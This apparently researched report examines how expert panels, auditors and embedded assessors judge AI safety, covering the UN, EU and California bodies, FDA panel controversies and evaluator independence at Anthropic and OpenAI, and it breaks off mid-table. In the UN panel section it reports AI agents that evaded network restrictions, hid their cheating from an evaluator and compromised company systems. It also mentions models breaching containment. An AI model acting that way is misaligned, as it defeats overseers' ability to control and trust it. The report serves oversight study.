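# Expert advisory panels for AI safety evaluation: design, authority and legitimacy when values are disputed

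## What expert panels are asked to judge about AI

An expert advisory panel is a group of experts whom an institution appoints to advise a decision-maker. Governments have used such panels for decades to judge medicines, air pollution and illegal drugs. More recently, AI companies, governments and international bodies have set up panels to help them judge whether AI systems are safe enough to build, release or leave running.

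Expert panels are asked widely varying questions about AI. The European Commission says its panel of 60 experts held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of AI models, and about recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design their own successors. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), California governor Gavin Newsom asked, among other things, whether a working "kill switch" for the most powerful models was technically feasible. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it wanted help defining what healthy interactions with AI look like for people of all ages.

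*Towards a Systematic Understanding of How to Institutionally Design Scientific Advisory Committees* (Hoffman, Ottersen and colleagues, 2018) defines a scientific advisory committee by three conditions: its members have relevant expertise, they advise decision-makers, and they base their advice mainly on research evidence from the natural or social sciences. The definition excludes research ethics boards, whose advice does not always rest on such evidence. For AI panels, "mainly" has to be read loosely, because research can show how teenagers use chatbots but can settle only part of what counts as healthy use.

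The decision-maker is the company leadership, official or legislature that receives the panel's advice and is accountable for what happens next. A panel's mandate is the written statement of which questions it may answer and in what form. An override is a decision by the decision-maker that departs from the panel's recommendation.

### Auditors, embedded assessors, regulators and board committees

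Expert panels tend to be asked what the standard for AI should be, whereas auditors check an organisation against a standard that someone else has written. California passed laws in September 2026 on who may do such audits for AI. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an audit under those laws assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs to comply with state law, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell these audits. An auditor can do that job well without any opinion on whether the law demands enough.

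An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access to its staff, models or records. Embedded assessors gather evidence themselves, while an expert panel mostly reads evidence that others have gathered. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, company laptops, office space and roughly the access that its own risk teams have, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations the following month. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to test claims, for example that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

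Regulators can compel companies to act. Recommendations that California published in November 2026 would let state officials order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous AI system, license auditors and revoke their licences, CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The experts who advised on that plan would have none of those powers. Similarly, the UN says its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

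A company's board committee is perhaps the easiest of these bodies to mistake for an advisory panel, because it too may issue recommendations. Unlike outside advisers, directors owe legal duties to the company and share in its decisions, and chief executives who lead such committees are in effect advising themselves. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions across all its projects, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would lead it.

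### From a test to a decision

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Getting from a test of the model to a decision about it takes four steps: a measurement, an estimate of the risk, a verdict on whether that risk is acceptable, and a recommended action. A panel's findings are its statements of what the evidence shows and any verdict that the risk is acceptable, which also depends on values. A recommendation is the panel's advice to the decision-maker on what to do.

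The developer recruits volunteers with no laboratory training and gives them a harmless stand-in for the real task. Half use the model and half use an ordinary internet search, and graders score both groups. The measurement is the difference between the groups' scores. Experts can dispute it because, say, the sample was small or the stand-in was too easy, but better testing could in principle settle such a dispute.

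A difference in test scores is not enough to estimate a risk. Someone also has to judge how many people would want to make a pathogen, how many of them would use this model, how much closer a better plan would bring them to a weapon, and how many people might die, and the test doesn't measure any of these. Newsom's order refers to several apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products, so some people would try, but a few known cases are a weak basis for estimating a rate.

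Reviewers often find fault with the step from data to estimate. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey about use of the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, given the sample size, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic had framed the survey and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to surveys of this type. A panel on pathogens would have to look for the same gap in reasoning.

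A panel's verdict is its judgment of whether a risk is acceptable, and members can disagree about this even when they all accept the same estimate of the risk. Suppose they agree that a model adds a one in 10,000 chance each year (an invented figure) of an outbreak that kills thousands. One member finds this acceptable because the same model speeds up vaccine research and will probably save more lives than it endangers. Another finds it unacceptable because the people who would die never agreed to the risk and the company keeps the profit. Neither has made a mistake about biology, and no further experiment would settle their disagreement. The verdict makes this disagreement about values visible, but values can also enter earlier without being stated, for instance in how much doubt a panel will tolerate before it calls a model safe. A risk threshold, which is a level of risk above which a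 system counts as unacceptable, makes verdicts more consistent across models, but somebody still has to choose the level.

An expert panel can recommend release, release with safeguards, delay or refusal. Several developers faced a version of this choice in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, describes how they released new models with additional safeguards after tests failed to rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In doing so, the companies treated a risk they could not exclude as acceptable with safeguards in place. Their decision was an engineering precaution, but it also involved a judgment about how much danger other people should bear.

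Mandates differ in which of these steps they let a panel take. The Expert Advisory Panel for the *International AI Safety Report* gives only technical feedback, on a text that makes no specific policy recommendations, so its work mostly stops at the estimate. California's experts instead started with proposed policies. Newsom's order had already listed four possible changes to the law: verification organisations based inside AI laboratories, independent checks on the safety documents that companies must file, the kill switch, and a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report. The experts were to help assess whether such measures were feasible and would work. The task of OpenAI's council is almost entirely to reach a verdict, because nobody can measure whether an interaction is healthy until someone has decided what "healthy" means.

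### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

An expert panel's advice can be right and still have no effect. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (David Cash and colleagues, 2003), an influential paper, argues that scientific advice is more likely to be effective when it is at once credible, legitimate and salient, meaning relevant to the decision. The paper drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on eruption warnings. A companion working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), defines the three terms more fully and includes cases from water management, crop research, El Niño forecasting and Atlantic fisheries.

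Credibility, for Cash and colleagues, is the degree to which an audience thinks the findings meet standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. Few audiences can check this for themselves, so they judge by who took part, which organisation ran the work, and whether "interests" seem to have decided the result. Relevance depends on whether the advice bears on a choice the audience faces and arrives in time for it. A farmer, for example, needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. Legitimacy depends on whether the audience thinks the process was unbiased and fair and took the audience's values and concerns into account.

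Perceived legitimacy depends on the audience, so the same panel can seem legitimate to a parliament but not to the public. A panel could also persuade people that an unfair process was fair, and few would say that such a panel had earned its influence. In the fuller sense, legitimacy is a rightful claim to influence the decision, one that even people who dislike the result could accept.

The UN's AI panel has strong scientific credibility on paper, but its legitimacy is disputed. The UN picked the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries, and it neither reviews nor approves their findings. The General Assembly agreed by consensus in August 2025 to create the panel, but when the members' appointment came up in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and voted no, along with Paraguay. Euronews (2026) gives the tally as 117 to 2, with Tunisia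 and Ukraine abstaining, which leaves about 70 of the UN's 193 members without a recorded position. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, sums up the objection as mandate overreach. Because that objection concerns who is entitled to judge, neither excellent members nor better science would resolve it. It came from the government of the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. Most of the states that voted seem to consider the panel credible and legitimate enough.

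Cash and colleagues make the strong claim that advice falling short on any one of the framework's criteria will probably fail, however well it does on the others. They also warn that meeting one criterion can make another harder to meet. For example, bringing decision-makers into the work helps experts ask useful questions but makes the answers look political. The framework has some support from outside environmental policy. D'Souza and Parkhurst interviewed 29 people about two malaria policies at the World Health Organization, and report in *When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough* that technically good evidence did not secure agreement even among specialists, who also cared about its relevance and the fairness of the process. But this evidence comes from cases and interviews, and Hoffman and colleagues found many opinion pieces but hardly any rigorous studies of what makes advisory committees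 effective. The criteria are probably best used to identify ways that a panel's advice could fail.

In the pathogen example, a virologist's specialist knowledge gives the panel credibility on the measurement and most of the estimate. That credibility begins to fall short at the verdict. Knowing how a virus spreads gives nobody a special right to say what risk the public should accept, and people who lose the argument will want to know who chose the virologist.

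### Bodies active in 2026

The table lists five advisory bodies and what ties each of them to a decision.

| Body | Who appoints it | Whom it advises | Must anyone answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The General Assembly, from a list by the Secretary-General | UN member states, through a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No; the UN describes its analysis as "non-prescriptive" |
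| EU Scientific Panel | The European Commission | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | No duty to act; the Commission may investigate after an alert |
| Expert Advisory Panel of the *International AI Safety Report* | Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate members | The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio | The writers consider its comments, but Bengio and colleagues keep full discretion |
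| California's expert group | The governor | The state's Government Operations Agency, which reports to the governor | No; the State of California order sets no duty to reply |
| Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | OpenAI | OpenAI | No; the company keeps responsibility for its decisions |

The EU panel's power is the most formal of the five. It can send an alert about a systemic risk to the AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. Under the Act, an alert allows the Commission to use its investigative powers.

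It is unclear whose advice California received. Newsom named four experts on 23 September 2026, in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, and the agency's recommendations were due on 16 November, less than eight weeks later. CalMatters reported that the panel drew them up, but the governor's office says in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that the agency developed the report in consultation with the experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services. This matters because an outsider can detect an override only by comparing what the advisers recommended with what the official then did, and a joint document makes that comparison harder.

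The five bodies are also less separate than they look in the table. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU one. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, is a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report* and one of California's four experts. If several of these panels agree about a risk, some of that agreement will be due to the same people working on more than one of them.

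## Who counts as an expert and how members are chosen

The same people sit on several AI panels partly because there are few to choose from. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told the European Commission in *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) that advanced expertise on AI risk was generally scarce around the world. How scarce it is depends on what counts as expertise, and appointing bodies differ on that.

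### What different experts know

In the pathogen example, people who have built large models would know how training shapes a model and how easily a determined user might get around its safeguards. People who test models would know how a result can mislead. A model may fail a task because the testers gave it clumsy instructions, or pass because its training data contained the answers. Neither group is likely to know which step novices usually fail at when they try to grow a virus, or whether the model's advice would get them past it, so the panel also needs a virologist. For the same reason, a panel on chatbots and mental health would need a psychiatrist, and a panel on hacking would need a security researcher.

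People who live with a technology also know things that specialists can miss. A parent might have noticed that a teenager turns to a chatbot mainly late at night, when nobody else is awake, which a test on daytime volunteers wouldn't pick up. Whether this counts as expertise depends partly on the definition. Under Hoffman and colleagues' definition of a scientific advisory committee, which rests on research evidence, the parent would probably be a witness rather than a member, able to inform the panel but with no say over its findings.

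The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) lists eight areas of expertise, and applicants had to qualify in at least one. Seven concern AI models, computer security or methods of assessing risk. The eighth covers nearly every other field where harm might occur, including biological and nuclear risks, manipulation of populations, discrimination and public health, so a virologist and a discrimination lawyer would have applied under the same heading.

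None of the eight areas is for people who speak from experience of being harmed. The Commission gave industry and civil society seats on a separate Advisory Forum, which it announced alongside the panel in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). This separation makes it harder to dismiss the panel's findings as a bargain between lobbies, but the groups most likely to speak for the public are absent when the panel decides whether a risk deserves an alert. The panel can partly make up for this by holding hearings with outsiders.

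The panel's early work has mainly required technical knowledge. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from November 2026, members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models breached containment. Writing good questions of that kind requires knowing what records a developer keeps. But the panel also discussed work on harmful manipulation and on chemical and biological risks, for which that knowledge will not be enough.

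### No agreed credential

No credential certifies expertise in AI risk the way board certification does for psychiatrists. The Commission required a PhD in a relevant area or "equivalent experience", plus "proven scientific impact" on AI research or on the study of AI's effects. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN panel, specifies "outstanding expertise in artificial intelligence and related fields". Both sets of criteria leave most of the judgment about who qualifies to whoever reads the applications.

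A better formula for deciding who counts as an expert seems unlikely soon. The technology changes faster than an examining body could revise a syllabus. Experts also get little feedback on their predictions. A weather forecaster learns within a day whether the forecast was right, but the catastrophes that most worry AI panels have not happened, so nobody has a record of predicting them correctly, and a good record on smaller harms may not carry over.

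People close to the process disagree about which background matters most. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Kai Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, complained that earlier European expert groups had consisted of AI generalists who were comfortable in policy discussions but far from the latest technology. He wanted people who had tested advanced models independently of the companies that built them, including some in their 20s and 30s. The Future of Life Institute wanted the law to name the required fields, from machine-learning architectures to ethics and social science, with particular attention to technical depth. The Commission kept the legal wording general and put the detailed list in its call for applicants, which it can rewrite for each new panel. That is sensible in such a fast-moving field, but it lets the Commission redefine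 who is qualified to advise it.

### How the seats are filled

The EU's procedure is the most detailed. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the European Commission first sets the number of seats, up to 60, after consulting the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission then publishes an open call. Applicants for the first panel had until 14 September 2025 to send a CV, a statement of what they could contribute and a declaration of interests.

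The Commission chooses members from the applicants and must appoint one to three nationals of each EU country and each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It may make an exception if a country has no qualified applicant or if the panel would otherwise lack necessary expertise. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these 30 countries. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender. Qualified applicants who are not appointed go on a reserve list, which the Commission can use to replace members during the two-year term.

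A spokesman for a Czech university told Metro.cz that more than 1,000 people applied (*Dva univerzitní odborníci z Ostravy budou v panelu EU pro umělou inteligenci*), though Zenner wrote only of "hundreds". The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 49 members from the 30 countries, where the minimum is 48. Every EU country has at least one member and seven have the maximum of three, but Liechtenstein has none.

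These quotas give each national authority at least one panel member from its own country, and they stop a few large countries from dominating the panel. Zenner objected that member states had pressured the Commission into accepting the quotas, and doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have someone ready for the job. The Future of Life Institute supported the national minimum, partly because it leaves around half the seats open. The four-fifths rule probably excludes more expertise than the national minimum does. It leaves 12 places for the rest of the world, including the United States, Britain, Canada and China, where much of the most advanced work takes place. The Commission filled 11 of them, which suggests that it would have had little trouble finding more experts from those countries. Outsiders can't tell how much expertise the panel lost this way, because they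 don't know whom the Commission turned down.

A nationality quota also does little to spread members across institutions. The panel's two Czech members work in the same faculty of a technical university in Ostrava.

The UN limits affiliation as well as nationality. No more than two members can share either, so this rule would also have let the Ostrava pair through. The resolution also excludes UN employees. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, issued an open call in October 2025. According to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies then reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO. Guterres recommended 40 names, giving "due consideration" to nominations from governments, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years.

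The 40 members come from 37 countries, according to a list published by IISD, a sustainable-development think tank. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and each of the others, including Britain and Saint Kitts and Nevis, has one. The members include Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Sonia Livingstone, who studies media literacy and rights in the digital environment. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, describes a mix of people from academia, business, civil society, government and international organisations.

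This spread helps the panel speak to governments that have no AI industry, but it reduces technical depth, since the country with the most leading developers gets at most two of the 40 seats. Governments in the Assembly must also approve the whole list, which let the United States turn an appointment of scientists into a vote on whether the panel should exist in its present form. The UN still moved faster than the EU, taking less than six months to go from the resolution to a full panel, while the Commission took nearly 15 months from its regulation.

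Each government or organisation participating in the *International AI Safety Report* nominates someone to its Expert Advisory Panel. A government that has chosen a panel member will find it harder to dismiss the report as foreign or biased. But the panel's mix of skills depends on more than 30 separate choices, and no single nominator is responsible for the balance. If most governments choose computer scientists, the panel will have too few biologists. Members may also feel some duty to the ministry that nominated them, even while serving as independent experts.

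Companies choose members by invitation, as OpenAI did for its well-being council. This is fast and lets a company approach the specialists it needs, who might never answer an open call. It also lets the company pass over likely critics without anyone outside knowing. The resulting panel can have large gaps in expertise, and OpenAI's council had no suicide-prevention specialist. A company that chooses every member can still face a fight over membership. In 2019, objections to one member helped bring down Google's new AI council.

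### What "fairly balanced" means

Rules about nationality and gender don't stop an appointing body from filling a panel with people who agree with each other. Neither the EU regulation nor the UN resolution requires a balance between people who think advanced AI is very dangerous and people who don't. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 comes closer, because it requires committees that advise federal agencies to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. The Act doesn't apply to companies, state governments or international bodies.

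The phrase "points of view" suggests a balance of opinions. The reference to functions suggests a balance of disciplines, since a committee on vaccines needs members who understand vaccines. Federal regulations also direct agencies to consider the groups that a committee's advice would affect, and courts have held that these groups should have some representation. This third standard is a balance of interests, and a committee can meet one of the three while failing the others.

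A recent case was mainly about members' fields of expertise. In 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., replaced all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, concluded that the new appointments did not comply with the Act and blocked 13 appointees from serving, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). Murphy accepted that many of them were accomplished in their own fields. But on a generous reading only six of the 15 members then serving had any meaningful experience with vaccines, and Murphy thought a committee of non-experts could not represent experts' points of view.

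That puts competence before balance of opinion, which seems the right order. Otherwise an official could claim to have balanced a committee by adding people with unusual opinions who know little about the subject. Murphy could apply the test because the committee's charter specifies what its members must know about. A judge asked whether someone has expertise in "artificial intelligence and related fields" would have much less guidance.

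Enforcing balance in court can disrupt a committee's work. The committee did not meet between the ruling and the appeal hearing in October 2026, and cancelled two meetings. The administration argued that the order kept Kennedy from rebuilding the committee, since a court might also block any new appointee. One appeal judge said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed the appointees to be blocked.

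### The FDA's panel on antidepressants in pregnancy

On 21 July 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, held a two-hour public discussion of SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants. Between 6 and 8% of pregnant women in the United States receive a prescription for one, according to Michigan Public (2025). The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, chose the ten panellists by invitation. RxISK's *Unsafe Safety Systems* (2025) reproduces an invitation describing "independent panels of scientific experts" who "may offer recommendations for regulatory action".

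The FDA's panel on SSRIs and pregnancy looked varied by discipline but was lopsided in opinion. Contemporary OB/GYN's *FDA panel convenes on SSRIs and pregnancy amid ongoing debate* (2025) lists perinatal psychiatrists, developmental biologists, epidemiologists and obstetricians among the participants. AP's *FDA’s New Expert Panels Are Rife With Financial Conflicts and Fringe Views* (2025) reports that several panellists had been expert witnesses against drugmakers, and that all but one of the others had publicly criticised the drugs. All but one of the experts called for a boxed warning, the most serious kind, on the drugs' labels.

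The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called the panel "alarmingly unbalanced". The American Psychiatric Association (2025) and 113 other organisations complained in a letter that only one of the ten members, Kay Roussos-Ross, was an expert in perinatal mental health (mental illness around pregnancy and birth). They also wrote that the panel had focused on possible harm to the baby and virtually ignored what untreated illness does to the mother.

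The critics' point about expertise is stronger than their point about opinions, because it concerns the main scientific difficulty. The Blaze's *FDA blasts politically driven criticism over review of SSRI health risks* quotes the panellist Adam Urato, who wanted the label to warn of preterm birth and preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine lists the same two complications among the risks of untreated depression. So when a woman who takes an SSRI gives birth early, the cause could be the drug, the depression or neither. Distinguishing between these requires people who know both the illness and the drug, and the critics counted one such person on the panel.

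The FDA had not disclosed how it picked the panellists. A spokesperson for Kennedy did not answer AP's specific questions, but said the panels were part of an effort to "apply rigorous, evidence-based standards" and modernise oversight. The FDA dismissed the criticism as politically driven, according to The Blaze, a conservative outlet.

The agency could have made a better case for the panel. The American Psychiatric Association and the college of obstetricians already recommend SSRIs as the first choice of medication for depression around pregnancy, so their view had shaped medical practice for years. A regulator that suspects the standard guidance misses something has good reason to hear from dissenters. But that reason supports a hearing where dissenters testify and specialists question them. The public can learn very little about what experts in general think from a vote of nearly ten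 to none among people invited for their doubts.

The balance rule may not apply here. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* that the legal scholars Joseph Ross Daval and Aaron Kesselheim point to a 1993 appeals court decision under which the Act covers groups that give advice "as a group, and not as a collection of individuals". At the FDA's hormone-therapy panel that same month, members gave short talks one after another, and the agency did not ask them to deliberate or answer a common question. Daval and Kesselheim think the FDA is exploiting a loophole and that a court might well see through it. Genevieve Kanter, a health policy scholar, thinks the panels are probably unlawful but doubts that anyone has enough to gain from suing.

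The FDA's regular advisory committees have standing members, who answer the agency's questions and vote in meetings that last five to 18 hours. In *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, KFF Health News counted only seven meetings since Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, compared with 22 in the same period a year earlier.

The informal panels have still had consequences. AP found that most of the doctors on the hormone panel prescribed the drugs or took part in an industry-linked campaign against their warning label. They urged the FDA to remove it. In November 2025 the agency asked manufacturers to remove the products' boxed warnings, and Makary said the change was "based on" the panel. The doctors may have been right, but Makary had already argued publicly that the labels overstated the risks, so the panel's agreement added little evidence.

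An AI panel would be harder to balance than either of these. Medicine has specialist societies whose guidance gives a rough idea of majority opinion, so outsiders can notice when a panel departs from it. The field of AI risk has no agreed boundary, so there is no agreed majority for a panel to reflect. Balance matters because a single member can shift a panel's estimate. An appointing body could at least publish the main disagreements it wanted represented on the panel and say which members hold which view. Critics could then argue about particular omissions.

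### Size, chair and diversity

Appointing bodies will find plenty of advice on how to build a panel but little data. A press summary from York University in Toronto describes 12 articles that Hoffman's team organised to help the World Health Organization improve its advisory committees. According to the summary, a committee's composition, chair, diversity and decision rules all matter, and small changes in design can make it much more effective. The project also looked at committee size.

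This is stated much more confidently than the evidence allows, given how few rigorous studies Hoffman and colleagues found. The project drew on case studies and on interviews with 35 senior WHO staff, and interviews can show what experienced people believe works, but not whether it does. To measure the effect of a chair, for example, a researcher would need many similar committees with different chairs and an independent way to tell good advice from bad. The summary gives no figures for any of these effects, and it offers no basis for saying that 60 members will advise better than ten, or that national diversity improves advice more than diversity of discipline.

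Current designs therefore rest mostly on judgment and politics, and they differ considerably. The UN panel's members elect two co-chairs from among themselves, one of whom must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one. The Commission appoints the EU panel's single chair after the panel votes on whom to recommend.

The size of a panel can also be misleading. For each task that the EU's AI Office sets its 60-member panel, the Commission, in consultation with the chair, may appoint one member to lead the work and two to contribute. On these tasks, the choice of those three may matter more than the choice of the other 57, though members can also start other work on their own initiative, including alerts.

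## Independence from the developers and governments being judged

The Commission can influence what the EU panel concludes simply by choosing who leads a task, even if it never changes a word of the result. There are other ways to influence a panel, so it helps to break independence into six questions:

- Who appoints the members, and who can remove them?
- Who pays?
- Who decides what the panel looks into?
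- Who controls access to the evidence?
- Who decides what the panel may publish?
- What other ties do members have to the people or organisations they are judging?

An evaluator can be independent in some respects but not others. METR is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, so OpenAI could not threaten to stop paying it. Yet METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and noted at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text.

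Apollo Research, by contrast, says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It turns down fees that depend on the outcome and any other grants or investments from those organisations, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules make it hard for a client to buy a particular result, but an unhappy client can still hire another evaluator next time.

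The answers also depend on whom the panel is judging. Under the EU's 2025 regulation, panel members should be independent from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, which is about as strict as a rule on company ties can be. However, the Commission appoints the members, and its own AI Office sets them tasks. That matters little when the panel assesses a developer, but it would matter more if the panel had to assess the AI Office's work. Similarly, METR has Britain's AI Security Institute as a donor and a paid contract with the EU's AI Office, so it is more independent of AI companies than of European governments.

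For most outside evaluations, the developer currently decides nearly all six questions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to developers' control of the data, logs and models that an evaluation needs. This control lets them largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that outside evaluators often get limited access and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

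### The UN panel

Governments argued about the UN panel's independence before the panel existed. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel, through which they could guide its administration, and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. A country with few AI researchers might fear that a panel without government input would ignore its problems, but governments can also use such a channel to put pressure on the panel.

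Almost everyone agreed on protecting the panel from big technology companies. Governments also wanted to protect it from the UN itself, where, Oweke writes, agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations. Member states were unwilling to make the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies the secretariat and hoped to draw on the many UN bodies that work on AI. The secretariat sits in that office anyway, according to *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), written by five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden. The office has its own policy mandate and had already helped to review the candidates for membership.

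The founding resolution left open how the panel would make its rules. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, and its biodiversity counterpart each have an assembly of member states that decides on conflicts of interest, report approval and the role of experts. The AI panel leaves these decisions to its own officers, two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. Oweke argues that the resolution is vague because governments could not agree on detailed principles.

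This arrangement keeps governments at a distance, but the officers write the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to themselves. The alternative has drawbacks too. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which Tucker and colleagues call that panel's most serious independence problem. IPCC assessments also take six to seven years, while the AI panel has to report every year. Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments could filter the AI panel's text similarly, though the UN says it neither reviews nor approves the findings.

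Oweke counts four members, out of 40, whose main job is at a big US technology company, and notes that some of these companies face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research. Four members cannot outvote the other 36, but they could still have a large influence on questions where few of their colleagues know how a frontier developer works.

So far the panel has not obviously been lenient towards the industry. In September 2026 it published a brief on an incident in which AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions, tried to hide their cheating from an evaluator, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports the brief's conclusion that stopping this incident offers no assurance that humans can keep control of more capable systems. But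 an alarming finding is weak evidence of independence from AI companies, because the heads of several of them were raising similar alarms that month. The companies' influence could just as easily affect which risks a panel studies.

Tucker and colleagues raised that possibility in July, after the panel's preliminary report. The report gave much more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. This emphasis matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Without doubting those members' integrity, the critics objected that the panel had not explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers couldn't tell whether catastrophic risk came first because it was more important or because of who was on the panel.

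Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel's financial disclosures. The panel named its funders, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money came from the technology sector. It did not give amounts, separate cash from help in kind, state any conditions, or publish declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture. But these omissions prevent outsiders from ruling it out, and publishing the figures would take the panel little effort.

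They made five proposals:

- The panel should publish its method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and deciding when members disagree.
- It should publish meeting summaries, the evidence it receives and its responses to expert feedback.
- It should show disagreements instead of smoothing them over.
- All members should publish declarations of interests, all donors' amounts and conditions should be public, and a standing committee should decide when a member must step aside.
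- Pooled or ring-fenced contributions should replace earmarked national donations, and a firewall should separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

Tucker and colleagues address the proposals on interests, funding and the secretariat to the member states and the UN, because the panel cannot restructure its own finances. Its members could still publish their own declarations without waiting for the UN or member states to act. Among other bodies, the European Medicines Agency keeps members' forms in a searchable public database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a committee that reviews confidential forms. Tucker and colleagues prefer public disclosure, and their own article discloses two ties that readers can weigh for themselves. Virginia Dignum, a co-author, sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and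 the site that published the article has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

The panel also depends on evidence that others produce. It warned in its report that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. But according to Tucker and colleagues, the panel relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, such as benchmark scores, without explaining how it accounted for where that evidence came from. A panel that runs no tests can do little about this unless someone independent has access inside the companies.

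### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site over three visits, and so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a Reuters story, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public information, but the researchers said the main conclusions remained.

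In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much better access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving them permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

In private, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at competing companies at the same time. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that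 evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

The table compares the terms METR got at Anthropic in October with those Apollo got at OpenAI in November. METR's terms come mainly from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and Apollo's from the announcements that Mowshowitz quotes.

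| Question | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessors? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which in many cases also approves individual team members |
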